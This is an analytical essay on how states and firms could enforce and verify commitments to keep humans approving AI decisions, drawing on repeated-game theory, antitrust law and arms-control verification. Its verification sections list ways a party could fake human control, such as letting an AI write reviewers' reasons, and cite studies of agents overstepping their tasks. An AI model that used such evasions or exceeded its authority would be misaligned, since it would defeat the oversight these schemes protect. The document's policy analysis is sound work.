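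Farrell conjectured in 1983 that only constant mutual defection would survive renegotiation in the prisoner's dilemma. *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (van Damme, 1986) showed that patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above their minmax payoffs with punishments that benefit the punisher. A review of the published version (1989) calls the conjecture "spectacularly wrong". Farrell and Maskin accepted the correction in a reply, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), and confirmed that cooperation survives for the same discount factors as before.

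They also proved a more general theorem, in which punishing a player requires a pair of actions that gives that player less than the agreement does, even when it responds as well as it can, and gives the other player at least as much as the agreement does. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in the proof and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions. The numbers for A and B do not depend on that proof.

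The prisoner's dilemma is a favourable case for punishment because B gains T − C by punishing, the same gain that tempted A to breach. If the parties are equal, one is therefore willing to punish whenever the other is tempted to breach. This remains true if each round with a breach endangers both parties, as long as the danger is small enough that breaching is still tempting.

However, this punishment has practical weaknesses. It still takes humans out of one party's decisions. B must also confirm that A, which has just broken the promise, is now keeping it. And A may refuse the punishment if complying alone would harm it too much. For example, an army for which a round of complying alone is worth −20 accepts only if its δ is at least 0.91. The parties could limit the punishment to decisions in which a temporary disadvantage would not threaten anyone's survival.

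Compensation avoids most of these problems because both parties keep humans in their decisions. Suppose A breaches and must then pay B, with both parties breaching until it does. With a δ of 0.86, any payment between about 2.3 and 14.3 works. A smaller payment would leave A with a profit from breaching, and A would refuse to make a larger one. Goldlücke and Kranz (2015) prove for a wide class of games that when players can make voluntary payments, simple schemes with stick-and-carrot punishments can deliver any payoffs that more complicated public strategies can. A government might find it humiliating to pay a rival for a breach it denies, but it could make a concession in another negotiation instead.

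### Punishments that keep people in place

Outside penalties can also spare human oversight. The costs and speeds in this table are rough judgements.

| Punishment | Who else pays or gains | How soon it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs or import bans | The punishing state's own buyers pay | Weeks to months |
| Chip export controls | Chip makers lose sales | Six months or more |
| Suspending another agreement | Everyone who benefits from it pays | At once |
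| Lost contracts | Customers pay to switch, rivals gain | When contracts end |
| Exclusion from shared infrastructure | Remaining members lose the offender's contribution | At once |
| Legal liability | Injured people gain compensation | Years |
| Publicity | Rivals gain customers | Days, if customers care |

While A is breaching and B keeps requiring human approval, B gets 0 per round and A gets 5 minus the penalty. The penalty must be more than 2 per round for A to prefer to stop. If B lifts the penalty as soon as A restores human approval, A keeps what it gained before B responded, so the penalty has to continue for a while after the breach ends.

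At that point B no longer has anything immediate to gain from a sanction. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), which models human governments sanctioning a misaligned AI, finds that a sanction is credible only if it costs less than the harm it would prevent. By analogy, B has a good reason to sanction a breach in progress, but once the breach is over it needs another reason, such as protecting its reputation with other rivals.

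Chip export controls would punish a state for a breach and also shrink its gain from the breach, because a country with fewer chips can run fewer AI systems in place of people. The controls work slowly because installed chips keep running. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that the speed of research grows with the square root of compute. On those assumptions, after six months without new chips, a country would have half the compute it would otherwise have had, and its own research would run at about 71% of the speed it would otherwise have reached. After a year, that figure would fall to 50%.

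Gan finds that cutting a lagging country's research lengthens the time it needs to catch up. But in Gan's example, about 81% of that country's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and chip controls do not stop that spread. Controls already in force for other reasons deter a breach only if the state that imposed them offers to lift them in return for compliance.

Linking the commitment to another agreement helps if the other agreement is easier to enforce. Suppose two states also have a trade agreement with T = 4, C = 3 and P = 0, which alone requires a δ of only 0.25. If a breach of either agreement ends both, a state's best breach is to break both at once. Adding the payoffs gives a threshold of (9 − 6)/(9 − 1), or about 0.38. A state with a δ of 0.40 would then keep both agreements, though it would break the oversight commitment on its own. Linking two identical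 agreements would not change the threshold. Linkage also makes the other state more tempted to forgive a breach, because punishing it means ending both agreements.

Courts and customers can enforce an agreement between firms within one country, but a court may be too slow. For the start-up with a yearly δ of 0.56, a judgment four years from now has only a tenth of its weight, so the penalty would have to be about 20 to cancel a gain of 2 today. If customers left after three months, a loss of only about 2.3 would cancel the same gain.

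Lost contracts are therefore a promising punishment, because rivals gain by taking the business. But customers may not mind the breach, and if the automated service is cheaper and more accurate, publicity about the breach might even attract buyers. A government that requires human approval in its own contracts could punish breaches more reliably. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models users who adjust their trust in AI developers alongside an institution that punishes unsafe developers, and finds that unsafe developers can persist or even dominate when enforcement is weak. The paper concerns unsafe products, so it applies to human oversight only by analogy.

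Exclusion works faster, and the firms could organise it themselves. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) studies groups that expel defectors. Expulsion can hurt the remaining members, which makes the threat less credible, but it can still promote cooperation. AI companies might be able to use expulsion from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's consortium for finding security weaknesses in critical infrastructure. According to *The "Safety" Cartel*, a commentary from July 2026, members have exclusive access to a powerful model and share sensitive technical information. An expelled member would lose access to both.

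### What competition law lets firms do together

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, forbids unreasonable restraints of trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains how this affects deals to slow AI development, and most of the reasoning also applies to deals that limit automated decisions. A court might see such a deal as a restriction on output. If it finds that the deal has no purpose except to restrict competition, the deal is illegal per se, and a safety justification is unlikely to change that. Otherwise, the court applies the rule of reason and weighs the deal's benefits to competition against its harms.

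Joint punishment may also violate antitrust law. US courts call an agreement among competitors to refuse to deal with someone a group boycott, and they condemn some boycotts outright. Holland & Knight cite a 1990 Supreme Court case against trial lawyers who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until their fees rose. AI companies that jointly denied a rival access to shared infrastructure would have to show that they were enforcing a safety rule and not removing a competitor. A statute for research joint ventures gives only partial protection.

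In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to collective restraint, not to a company slowing down by its own decision. If courts accept that distinction, the punishment that the law most clearly leaves open to a single firm is the self-harming one, in which it stops keeping humans in its own decisions.

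Current and former US antitrust officials mostly doubt that AI companies need a special exemption to cooperate on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Justice Department antitrust head Stanley Woodward suggested that existing law can accommodate safety cooperation and offered to meet any lab that had concerns. The department can also review a proposed collaboration in advance. A 2014 policy statement made it fairly safe for firms to share technical information about cyber threats. By analogy, firms could probably share evidence of a dangerous system more easily than agree to punish its owner.

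There is little written guidance on collaboration between competitors. The agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024. They had last issued such guidelines in 2000 and were still revising them in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September, Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported an attempt to change the law. Lawmakers and some smaller companies worry that an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) shows that the need for special protection was still being debated in mid-November.

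A large firm that acts alone also faces some legal risk. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the European Commission adopted new guidance in 2026 on how dominant companies can illegally exclude others. Punishment by a regulator would avoid many of these difficulties, but it would replace the self-enforcing agreement with ordinary regulation and would apply only within the regulator's jurisdiction.

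### Unequal parties

An agreement fails if even one necessary party prefers to leave it. Suppose A has the better AI, so mutual breach is worth 2 to A and 0.5 to B, and the other payoffs stay the same. The lowest δ at which each would keep the promise is then 0.67 for A and 0.44 for B. If both have a δ of 0.60, B would keep the promise and A would break it.

More favourable terms for A can solve this. If complying gives A 3.5 and B 2.5, perhaps because the commitment exempts some decisions where A's AI is strongest, A's threshold falls to 0.50, B's rises to 0.56, and both comply. The parties could instead find an extra penalty for A, but a country with its own chip industry and a large home market may be hard to hurt.

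Better terms would require much larger concessions if A expects to win an open contest. If mutual breach is worth 3.5 to A, it prefers that to the 3 it gets from mutual compliance, and B cannot deter it by threatening to remove B's own people from decisions. In principle, outside sanctions worth about 0.8 per round would be enough to deter A at a δ of 0.86. But A would have had no reason to sign the agreement, so B would have to coerce a stronger rival into it.

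A weak party may also be unwilling to carry out the punishment that works best between equals, in which the violator complies alone while the other party automates. If B's AI is poor, punishing A this way might be worth only 2 to B, while renewed cooperation would be worth 3, so B would rather forgive.

Farrell and Maskin find that two colluding firms can sustain the highest joint profit with renegotiation-proof threats only if neither firm's share is too small. Each needs almost a third of the profit if they compete on price, and more than a ninth if they compete on quantity. These results describe cartels, but by analogy a very one-sided oversight commitment might be fragile even between patient parties.

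The weaker party can also limit how long an agreement lasts. In Gan's model of a pause, both countries keep the agreement until month 18.9 if each would win half the control in a contested race. If the leader would win 55%, the agreement lasts only until month 10.8, and at 60% only until month 2.9, because the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to break the agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes an arrangement between two firms in which the firm that is behind always races and only the leader ever pauses.

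## How could one party check that another keeps humans in its decisions?

B has to discover a breach before punishing it. Under many arms treaties, inspectors look for forbidden objects. An oversight commitment instead forbids a way of making decisions, so inspectors need evidence of what people did, which they may not get from examining the machine alone.

### What counts as human control

Approval amounts to human control only if a person was present, had the authority to refuse, had enough time and information, and used judgment. Checking each condition requires different evidence.

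| Condition | Evidence an inspector could check | How a party could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Identity keys, video of the console | Lend the key to a colleague or a program |
| Authority to refuse | Refusals that stopped an action | Stage a few refusals, punish real ones |
| Time and information | Time stamps, a copy of what the screen showed | Leave a request open before approving it |
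| Judgment | Reactions to planted errors, written reasons | Warn reviewers about tests, let an AI write the reasons |

A party can most easily show that a human was present, because presence leaves physical traces. The hardest thing to show is that the person used judgment, because their approval looks the same whether they thought carefully or had stopped reading.

An agreement can set a strict or lax standard for what the human must know before deciding. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) want commanders to hold fire unless they can tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's own assessment. An inspector could not enforce a rule as vague as the US directive on autonomous weapons, which Gubrud and Altmann complain left it unclear whether an operator has to point a cursor at the target or can just say "Go".

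Review time is easier to check. Suppose a bank decides 10,000 loan applications a day and employs five reviewers for eight hours each. Each application then gets about 14 seconds, which the other party can work out from the payroll alone. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) borrows the term "span of control" from management theory for a related limit, the number of AI agents that one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. This limit varies with the task, so the parties would need a separate figure for each class of decision.

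AI agents at leading laboratories already do too much for people to approve most of it. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. That implies that people review 0.0001% of agent activity or less. A laboratory that wanted to promise human approval could promise it only for a few important decisions, such as whether to start a large training run.

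### Approval without judgment

People who review an AI's proposals often approve nearly all of them. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This does not prove that users were inattentive, since most requests were probably harmless. If 3% were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%.

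Anthropic's test on commands known to be dangerous is more informative. The website Hyrax reports that human testers caught 143 of 1,053 commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier caught 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It made automated review the default on several subscription plans on August 14, 2026, as Hightower (2026) notes, and business customers who used it submitted about 25% more code changes. But a separate experiment also found that people approved many actions that went too far. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) asked 34 participants to approve or refuse seven actions each in which an AI agent overstepped its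 task, and they approved 96 of the 238 (40%).

Reviewers don't always accept what an AI proposes. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes one study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time and others in which they frequently overrode such advice. According to Hyrax, Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that people pay more attention to a whole plan than to a small step late in a long series. An oversight commitment that requires approval of a few large decisions may therefore protect human judgment better than one that requires approval of everything.

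An inspector learns little from how often a reviewer agrees with the AI, because the AI may be right. Planted errors are better evidence. Suppose the inspector mixes 20 bad proposals in with the real ones and sets a pass mark of 10. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of errors would spot about 16 of them, and one as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would spot about 3. Each has less than one chance in a thousand of getting the wrong result. The test fails if the party being inspected can warn its reviewers, and nobody could safely plant false targets in a real battle.

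*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists working practices that make reviewers more careful, and some of them would also leave evidence. If reviewers must record their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, an inspector can count how often they change it afterwards. If they must give reasons whether they agree or disagree with the AI, an inspector can read a sample of those reasons. A party could still disguise automation, since a language model can write plausible reasons, but faking a year of consistent records takes more effort than faking approval clicks.

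### Why inspecting the equipment settles little

Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, notes that the same armed drone can attack under remote control or choose its own targets, depending only on its software. Armed forces would consider an inspection of that software far too intrusive. Even if they allowed it and the inspector found nothing, they could upload a different version soon afterwards. In a bank the change might be even smaller, such as raising the loan size above which an application goes to a person.

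A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays and other visible fittings. But around 40 countries already own such drones and are unlikely to give them up.

Gubrud and Altmann argue that a militarily useful autonomous weapon needs extensive testing in autonomous mode, and that a state would find it difficult to hide tests on that scale. Watching for such tests is more likely to reveal a new type of weapon than a small change to an existing one, and states that can do more of their testing in simulation have fewer physical tests to hide.

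### A sealed record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann's solution is to check human control after an attack. Altmann's later article updates the scheme, which works as follows:

1. The operator and the commander, who may be the same person, unlock the weapon with physical keys that carry their identity codes.
2. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The recording runs from just before the choice of target until shortly after the order to fire, and the state keeps it.
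3. Software computes a hash of the recording. This is a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered a single bit, and nobody can reconstruct the recording from it. A "glass box", a device whose design is open to everyone, stores the hash with the time of the order.
4. The control station sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately logs the moment of firing. The order has to come first.
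5. An international treaty organisation collects the hashes during periodic inspections or over a secure connection.
6. Months later, the organisation picks some attacks at random, or because another state has raised doubts, and asks for the original recordings. It computes the hashes again and compares them with the ones it holds.

Doubts might arise if a weapon reacted faster than a person could, or if a swarm split into more independent groups than the available operators could plausibly control. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already routinely record remote-control attacks. Both versions of the scheme make exceptions for some defensive systems, such as those that must shoot down incoming missiles before a person could decide.

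The recordings are good evidence that an operator was present, and they show how much time and information the operator had. Their main weakness is that a hash can only reveal changes made after a recording is sealed. A state could let a computer choose the target and have a soldier press the button on cue, and the hashes would still match. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is hard to prove that a command was a particular person's act.

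Jamming is another problem. If an enemy jams the link, the second glass box may never receive its code, so an honest state could look guilty. A state also has the most to gain from letting the weapon decide when the link is jammed. Weapons that destroy themselves on impact need different rules, which Altmann says nobody has yet worked out. A state could also keep some weapons unregistered and without a glass box, or refuse to hand over its recordings. Altmann calls for systematic research on cheating.

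The delay matters less in peacetime than in a short war. Altmann expects the proof to take months, and probably not much more than a year. The patient party from earlier sections, with a yearly δ of 0.86, still complies if its rival can discover a breach and respond within about four and a half years. But if a war ends in six months, the proof would arrive too late to affect it.

A bank could similarly seal a record of each loan decision and send the record's hash to its regulator. This would be easier than in the military case because nobody jams the bank's connections and the regulator can question the applicant.

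### What data-centre checks can show

Many of the decisions an oversight commitment might cover happen in data centres, where there is no event like a missile launch to investigate. Two recent studies examine how states could verify agreements about AI development there, though neither concentrates on human approval. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers limits on large training runs, among other goals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check rules on AI work that occupies thousands of chips for several months.

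In the simplest method, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras so that nobody can move a chip unnoticed. The operator then declares what the chips are doing, and inspectors check whether the declared work accounts for all of the chips' running time. They might re-run parts of that work on computers both sides trust.

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can confirm how the site used 7 million of them, the remainder equals about 280 chips running all month. That gap may be tolerable in an agreement about training runs that need thousands of chips, but 280 chips could make a great many automated decisions. Baker and colleagues say that most of their methods are unlikely to catch small-scale AI use.

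Inspectors could also use power consumption and network traffic to classify a workload, for example to tell whether chips are training a model or running a finished one. Baker and colleagues consider this method too coarse to check rules on specific kinds of use. It cannot detect human approval, since a chip draws the same power whether its output goes to a reviewer or straight to a weapon.

| Method | What it shows about the AI | What it shows about who decides |
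|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How much AI a site could run | Nothing |
| Chip accounting | Whether declared work explains the chips' running time | Very little |
| Workload classification | Whether chips are training or running a model | Nothing |
| Certificates signed by chips | Which model and code produced an output | Possibly whether the software waited for approval |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Undeclared projects | Whether reviewers could refuse, and did |

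Certificates come closest to a technical check on human approval. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would sign a certificate stating which model and code produced an output. If that code held back each output until a reviewer signed it, the certificate would be evidence of an approval step. It would not prove that a human approved the output, because a program could hold the reviewer's digital key.

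People are the best source of evidence about who makes the decisions. Scher and Thiergart note that interviews and whistleblowers can test whether a developer is following loosely defined commitments, while many technical tools can check only narrow claims. An inspector could ask reviewers what happens when they say no. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly meet staff in person, so that an employer cannot easily stop someone from reporting a breach.

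Large projects have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. The number of witnesses could fall as AI takes over the work, so a party that removes people from its decisions also removes those who could report it. Dismissing them might be a warning sign. Baker and colleagues also suggest that AI systems doing engineering work could be trained to refuse to help with violations and to report them. People could remove that training, but they would then be potential witnesses.

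### Rules built into the hardware

A chip could also enforce the commitment by blocking any action that a person has not approved. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses a device that would sit beside an AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The device could report what the chip has done or block forbidden work. States might use it to prove to one another that their drones require a human in the loop.

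If a device only reports, a state can still switch it off and breach. A device that blocks also makes the breach itself harder, so the agreement relies less on the threat of punishment. Suppose, in the running example, that getting round the lock reduces A's payoff by 2, once. A then gets 3 instead of 5 in the first round of a breach, the same as it gets by complying. If B responds in the next round, A loses by breaching, however impatient it is.

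But if B fails to notice, A gets the full 5 in each later round. With a yearly δ of 0.86, the lock gives B only about one more year to discover the breach and respond, so B still needs a way to detect tampering.

The device also has to withstand a state's attempts to break it, and similar technology has a poor record. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who defeated an Intel security module with a laptop in 2020. Manufacturers usually can't fix hardware flaws after production, and replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

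Inspectors could take some devices apart to look for tampering. If they examine a random one in every thousand, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered devices, but only about a 10% chance if 100 were altered. A data centre would need many more than 100 devices, but that is enough to equip a hundred drones.

For weapons, the proposal leaves basic questions open. Engineers would have to turn "a human approves each attack" into a rule that a chip can check. They would also have to stop a state from swapping in an unrestricted chip when war begins, and other states would need a way to confirm this without learning too much about the weapon. A chip cannot easily detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is carrying parcels or bombs.

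A lock also gives power to whoever controls its rules, possibly including the power to disable a rival's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### Why a party may refuse inspection

Even a party that intends to comply may refuse these checks because they could expose its secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections can reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. Their model is about weapons and applies to human oversight by analogy.

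In the model, state A offers state B concessions if B does not arm. B can try to arm secretly in any round. Each attempt costs k and succeeds with probability q. A successful attempt becomes visible at once. A learns of an unsuccessful one with detection probability d, the chance per round that a breach sets off an alarm. Let V be the total value that both states would lose if the deal collapsed, and G the amount by which being armed would leave B better off than a collapse would. The most A can offer B for complying is V, so a deal without inspections is possible only if

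δ[q + d(1 − q)]V ≥ δqG − k

The left side is the reward B risks losing, weighted by the chance that A finds out. The right side is what B expects to gain by cheating.

For example, let δ be 0.99 and let the disputed goods be worth 100 in total over time. If the deal collapses, A gets 50 and B gets 40, so V is 10. B would get 70 once armed, so G is 30, and each attempt costs 1. A has to detect at least 11% of failed attempts if each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and at least 37% if the chance is 20%. A rival that can arm quickly therefore needs closer monitoring.

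If spying can't achieve that, B could admit inspectors, but what they learn might help A win a war or an arms race. In the same example, with a 20% chance of success, no deal is possible if inspections raise the value of such a conflict to A from 50 to more than about 55. A's best alternative and B's option of shutting the inspectors out would then be worth more together than the deal. An inspection system that catches 60% of attempts and raises the conflict's value to 52 would work, but one that catches 90% and raises it to 57 would not.

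Coe and Vaynman prove that without this trade-off, some level of imperfect inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Their model probably understates how much detection a commitment to human oversight needs, because a successful switch to automated decisions could stay hidden.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use what they revealed to overthrow its government. The inspections never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections for fear of exposing its military weaknesses. The most successful limits in that period covered large warships, which spies could monitor. This trade-off between monitoring and security is unlikely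 to explain every failure. Coe and Vaynman find it in virtually every Cold War arms negotiation, but Fearon doubts that monitoring was the main obstacle in the early Cold War.

A technology with both civilian and military uses is harder to inspect when the two uses look alike, because inspectors need more access, and when it is part of many other activities, because that access reveals more. Civilian nuclear plants can make material for bombs, but they are fairly isolated, so a state can open them without exposing its forces. Satellite technology is harder to inspect. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. It also said that inspections could disclose too much.

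AI is more like the satellites. Military and civilian systems can use the same chips and similar code, and both armies and companies use AI for many purposes. This is a reason to limit what states do with AI instead of what they own, since outsiders can sometimes observe actions without entering a secret facility. An oversight commitment limits what states do, but human approval is one of the hardest actions to infer from its effects, so the parties would still have to open some records.

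### Limiting what inspectors learn

States can sometimes improve the trade-off through managed access, in which they let inspectors check one claim but hide as much else as possible. Nuclear inspectors have long worked with escorts from the country they are visiting. Under the sealed-record scheme, a state at first gives the treaty organisation meaningless codes, and releases selected recordings only when they no longer matter to the fighting.

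Baker and colleagues propose similar protections for data centres. Both sides would examine the monitoring devices for hidden functions, and the inspected state would physically restrict what data could leave the building. Inspectors could question staff only within an agreed scope. Scher and Thiergart suggest that states might jointly build an AI system to review secret code and report only whether it complies. Both states would need to trust that system, which would be an attractive target for sabotage. Firms can instead admit outside evaluators under confidentiality agreements.

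Coe and Vaynman anticipate part of this reply. They find that letting states negotiate how much to reveal does not help if every level of inspection is either too weak for one side or too revealing for the other. Managed access can help when it exposes fewer secrets for the same level of detection. In the numerical example, it might lower the value of conflict to A from 57 to 52 without making breaches harder to detect.

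Every restriction on what inspectors may see also makes a breach easier to hide, and the best evidence of judgment is often the most secret. To decide whether an officer had good reason to approve an attack, an inspector would want to see the intelligence behind it. A state might allow that a year later for a single strike on a truck, but probably never for an attack that relied on a spy. Military inspectors may therefore have to settle for evidence of whether an officer was present and how long the review took, while a bank regulator can also read reviewers' reasons and test them with planted errors.

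## What happens when the evidence of a breach is unreliable?

Inspectors who see only part of what a party does will sometimes miss a breach or accuse a party that complied. Both errors weaken the threat of punishment, and false accusations also get compliant parties punished.

### An alarm that can be wrong

Suppose that at the end of each round an alarm may sound, and both parties can see whether it does. It sounds with probability d, the detection probability, if one party breached, and with probability f, the false-alarm rate, if both complied. MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) teaches this subject with a very similar game, in which two players choose whether to exert effort or shirk and then see one yes-or-no signal.

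B cannot learn more about a breach from its own payoff than from the signal. The table shows B getting 0 instead of 3 when A breaches, but the lecture explains that these are average payoffs. B's payoff in a particular round depends only on B's own choice and the signal.

Let both parties comply until the alarm sounds and then breach forever. If V is the value of complying from now on, then

V = C + δ[(1 − f)V + fP/(1 − δ)]

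If A breaches once and then goes back to complying, it gets

T + δ[(1 − d)V + dP/(1 − δ)]

Let W stand for V − P/(1 − δ), which is how much more the agreement is worth to A than permanent mutual breach. Comparing the two expressions, A complies if

T − C ≤ δ(d − f)W

The left side is the immediate gain from breaching. The right side is the extra risk of an alarm multiplied by what A would lose. The first equation also gives W = (C − P)/(1 − δ(1 − f)), and substituting this leads to

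δ ≥ (T − C)/[(d − f)(C − P) + (1 − f)(T − C)]

In the running example T − C and C − P are both 2, so the condition becomes

δ ≥ 1/(1 + d − 2f)

A perfect alarm (d = 1, f = 0) gives the familiar 0.5. The table shows the lowest δ for worse ones.

| | f = 0 | f = 0.05 | f = 0.2 | f = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **d = 0.9** | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| **d = 0.5** | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.91 | Fails |
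| **d = 0.25** | 0.80 | 0.87 | Fails | Fails |

False alarms do more damage than missed breaches. Even if half of all breaches are missed, the damage is limited because a party that keeps breaching faces the same risk of detection every round. Each percentage point added to f raises the threshold for δ as much as losing two points of d, because false alarms reduce the extra risk that a breach brings and also shorten the cooperation A can expect if it complies. When d is 0.5 and f is 0.25, this strategy fails for every δ. With these payoffs, it can work only if a breach more than doubles the chance of an alarm. If T were 9 instead of 5, a breach would have to more than quadruple that chance.

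Inspectors can often reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence before they report a breach, but they then miss more breaches. Suppose a stricter standard cuts the false-alarm rate f from 0.2 to 0.05 and the detection rate d from 0.5 to 0.3. The lowest δ that sustains the agreement falls from 0.91 to 0.83, so the stricter standard is better even though it misses most breaches in any one round.

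Even when the threat prevents every breach, a false alarm eventually ends the agreement for good. With f at 0.05, this happens after 20 rounds on average. A's average payoff per round, with later rounds counting for less, is (1 − δ)V. At a δ of 0.9 and a d of 0.5, this is 1 + 0.2/0.145, or about 2.4, instead of the 3 that A would get if the agreement lasted. At a δ of 0.99, it is only about 1.3, because the rounds after the collapse count for more. Permanent punishment therefore makes little sense for patient parties with unreliable evidence.

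### Punishing for a limited time

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out an alternative for cartels. Their firms agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, and the price also falls when demand is weak. The firms choose a trigger price, and whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods before resuming the cartel. A firm that secretly produces more earns more now but raises the risk of a return to competition, and the firms set the terms so that the gain is not worth the risk.

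By analogy, A and B could both remove people from their decisions for a few rounds after an alarm and then bring them back. With δ at 0.9, d at 0.5 and f at 0.05, four rounds are enough:

| Length of mutual breach after an alarm | Does it deter a breach? | Average payoff if both comply otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 rounds | Not quite | 2.78 |
| 4 rounds | Yes | 2.73 |
| 10 rounds | Yes | 2.55 |
| Permanent | Yes | 2.38 |

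Shorter punishments recover more than half of the loss, but they require more patience. A four-round punishment works only if δ is at least about 0.82, while a permanent one works once δ reaches 0.71.

In Green and Porter's model, firms punish each other even though they know that nobody cheated. No firm ever breaks the agreement, because doing so is unprofitable, so every firm can infer that a low price reflects weak demand. They still start a price war, because if they ignored low prices, they would lose the threat that makes restraint worthwhile and firms would start to cheat. During the price war, each firm does best to compete because the others are competing.

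That reasoning is sound for an equilibrium, but two governments that can talk to each other would be strongly tempted to agree that the alarm was false and carry on. Farrell and Maskin's doubt about punishments that also hurt the punisher therefore applies even more strongly here, since the parties would be hurting themselves over a breach that neither believes happened.

If the parties do follow the agreement, an occasional breakdown is not evidence that it has failed. Green and Porter showed that repeated price wars can be part of how a working cartel enforces its agreement. Economists had previously read them as a series of failed attempts to form a cartel.

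If A and B respond to alarms with punishments that hurt them both, false alarms will lower their average payoff however patient they are. Let L be the payoff each party loses from an alarm, valued at the time it chooses whether to comply. To deter a breach, (d − f)L must be at least T − C. Honest parties lose fL per round on average, so their loss is at least f(T − C)/(d − f). In the example this is 0.05 × 2/0.45, or 0.22, which limits the average payoff to 2.78. *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) describes an earlier result of this kind, by Radner, Myerson and Maskin in 1986. In that model, business partners see only whether their joint project succeeded, and their best equilibria stay below full efficiency at every discount rate.

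The parties can reduce the loss by promising less. Green and Porter note that the best cartel gives up some profit in normal periods so that it needs fewer or shorter price wars. Suppose a narrower oversight commitment leaves the most tempting decisions to AI, so that keeping it is worth 2.9 to each party and breaching it unilaterally is worth only 3.4. The best average payoff is then about 2.84, slightly more than the stricter commitment allows.

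### Evidence that shows who breached

In Green and Porter's model, firms have to punish jointly because the price does not reveal which firm overproduced and they cannot punish one firm separately. Parties to an oversight commitment might do better if there were a separate alarm for each party's breaches.

Suppose each party's alarm sounds with probability 0.5 if that party breaches and 0.05 if it complies. When A's alarm sounds, A pays B 5 in the next round. A breach then raises A's expected payment by 0.45 × 5, which is worth about 2.03 today at a δ of 0.9, slightly more than the gain of 2 from breaching. A would rather pay than see the agreement collapse, since paying leaves it with 25 and permanent mutual breach would leave it with 10. False alarms still happen, but over time each party receives about as much as it pays, so the average payoff stays at 3. But each party now profits from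 false alarms about the other, so neither can be in charge of the other's alarm.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin proved in 1994 that noise in public signals need not prevent cooperation between patient players. Their theorem keeps the full-dimensionality condition from the earlier folk theorem and adds a condition on the signals, which *Asymptotic Value of Monitoring Structures in Stochastic Games* (2023) calls pairwise full rank. Roughly, any player's deviation must change the pattern of signals, and deviations by different players must produce different patterns. Sufficiently patient players can then sustain nearly any feasible payoffs above their minmax payoffs.

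With two parties that each have two choices, the condition requires at least three possible signals. One shared yes-or-no alarm has only two, so it doesn't meet the condition. Two separate alarms have four possible results and do meet it, even if d is 0.06 and f is 0.05. The theorem requires only that the evidence differ, however slightly, because enough patience can make up for a small difference.

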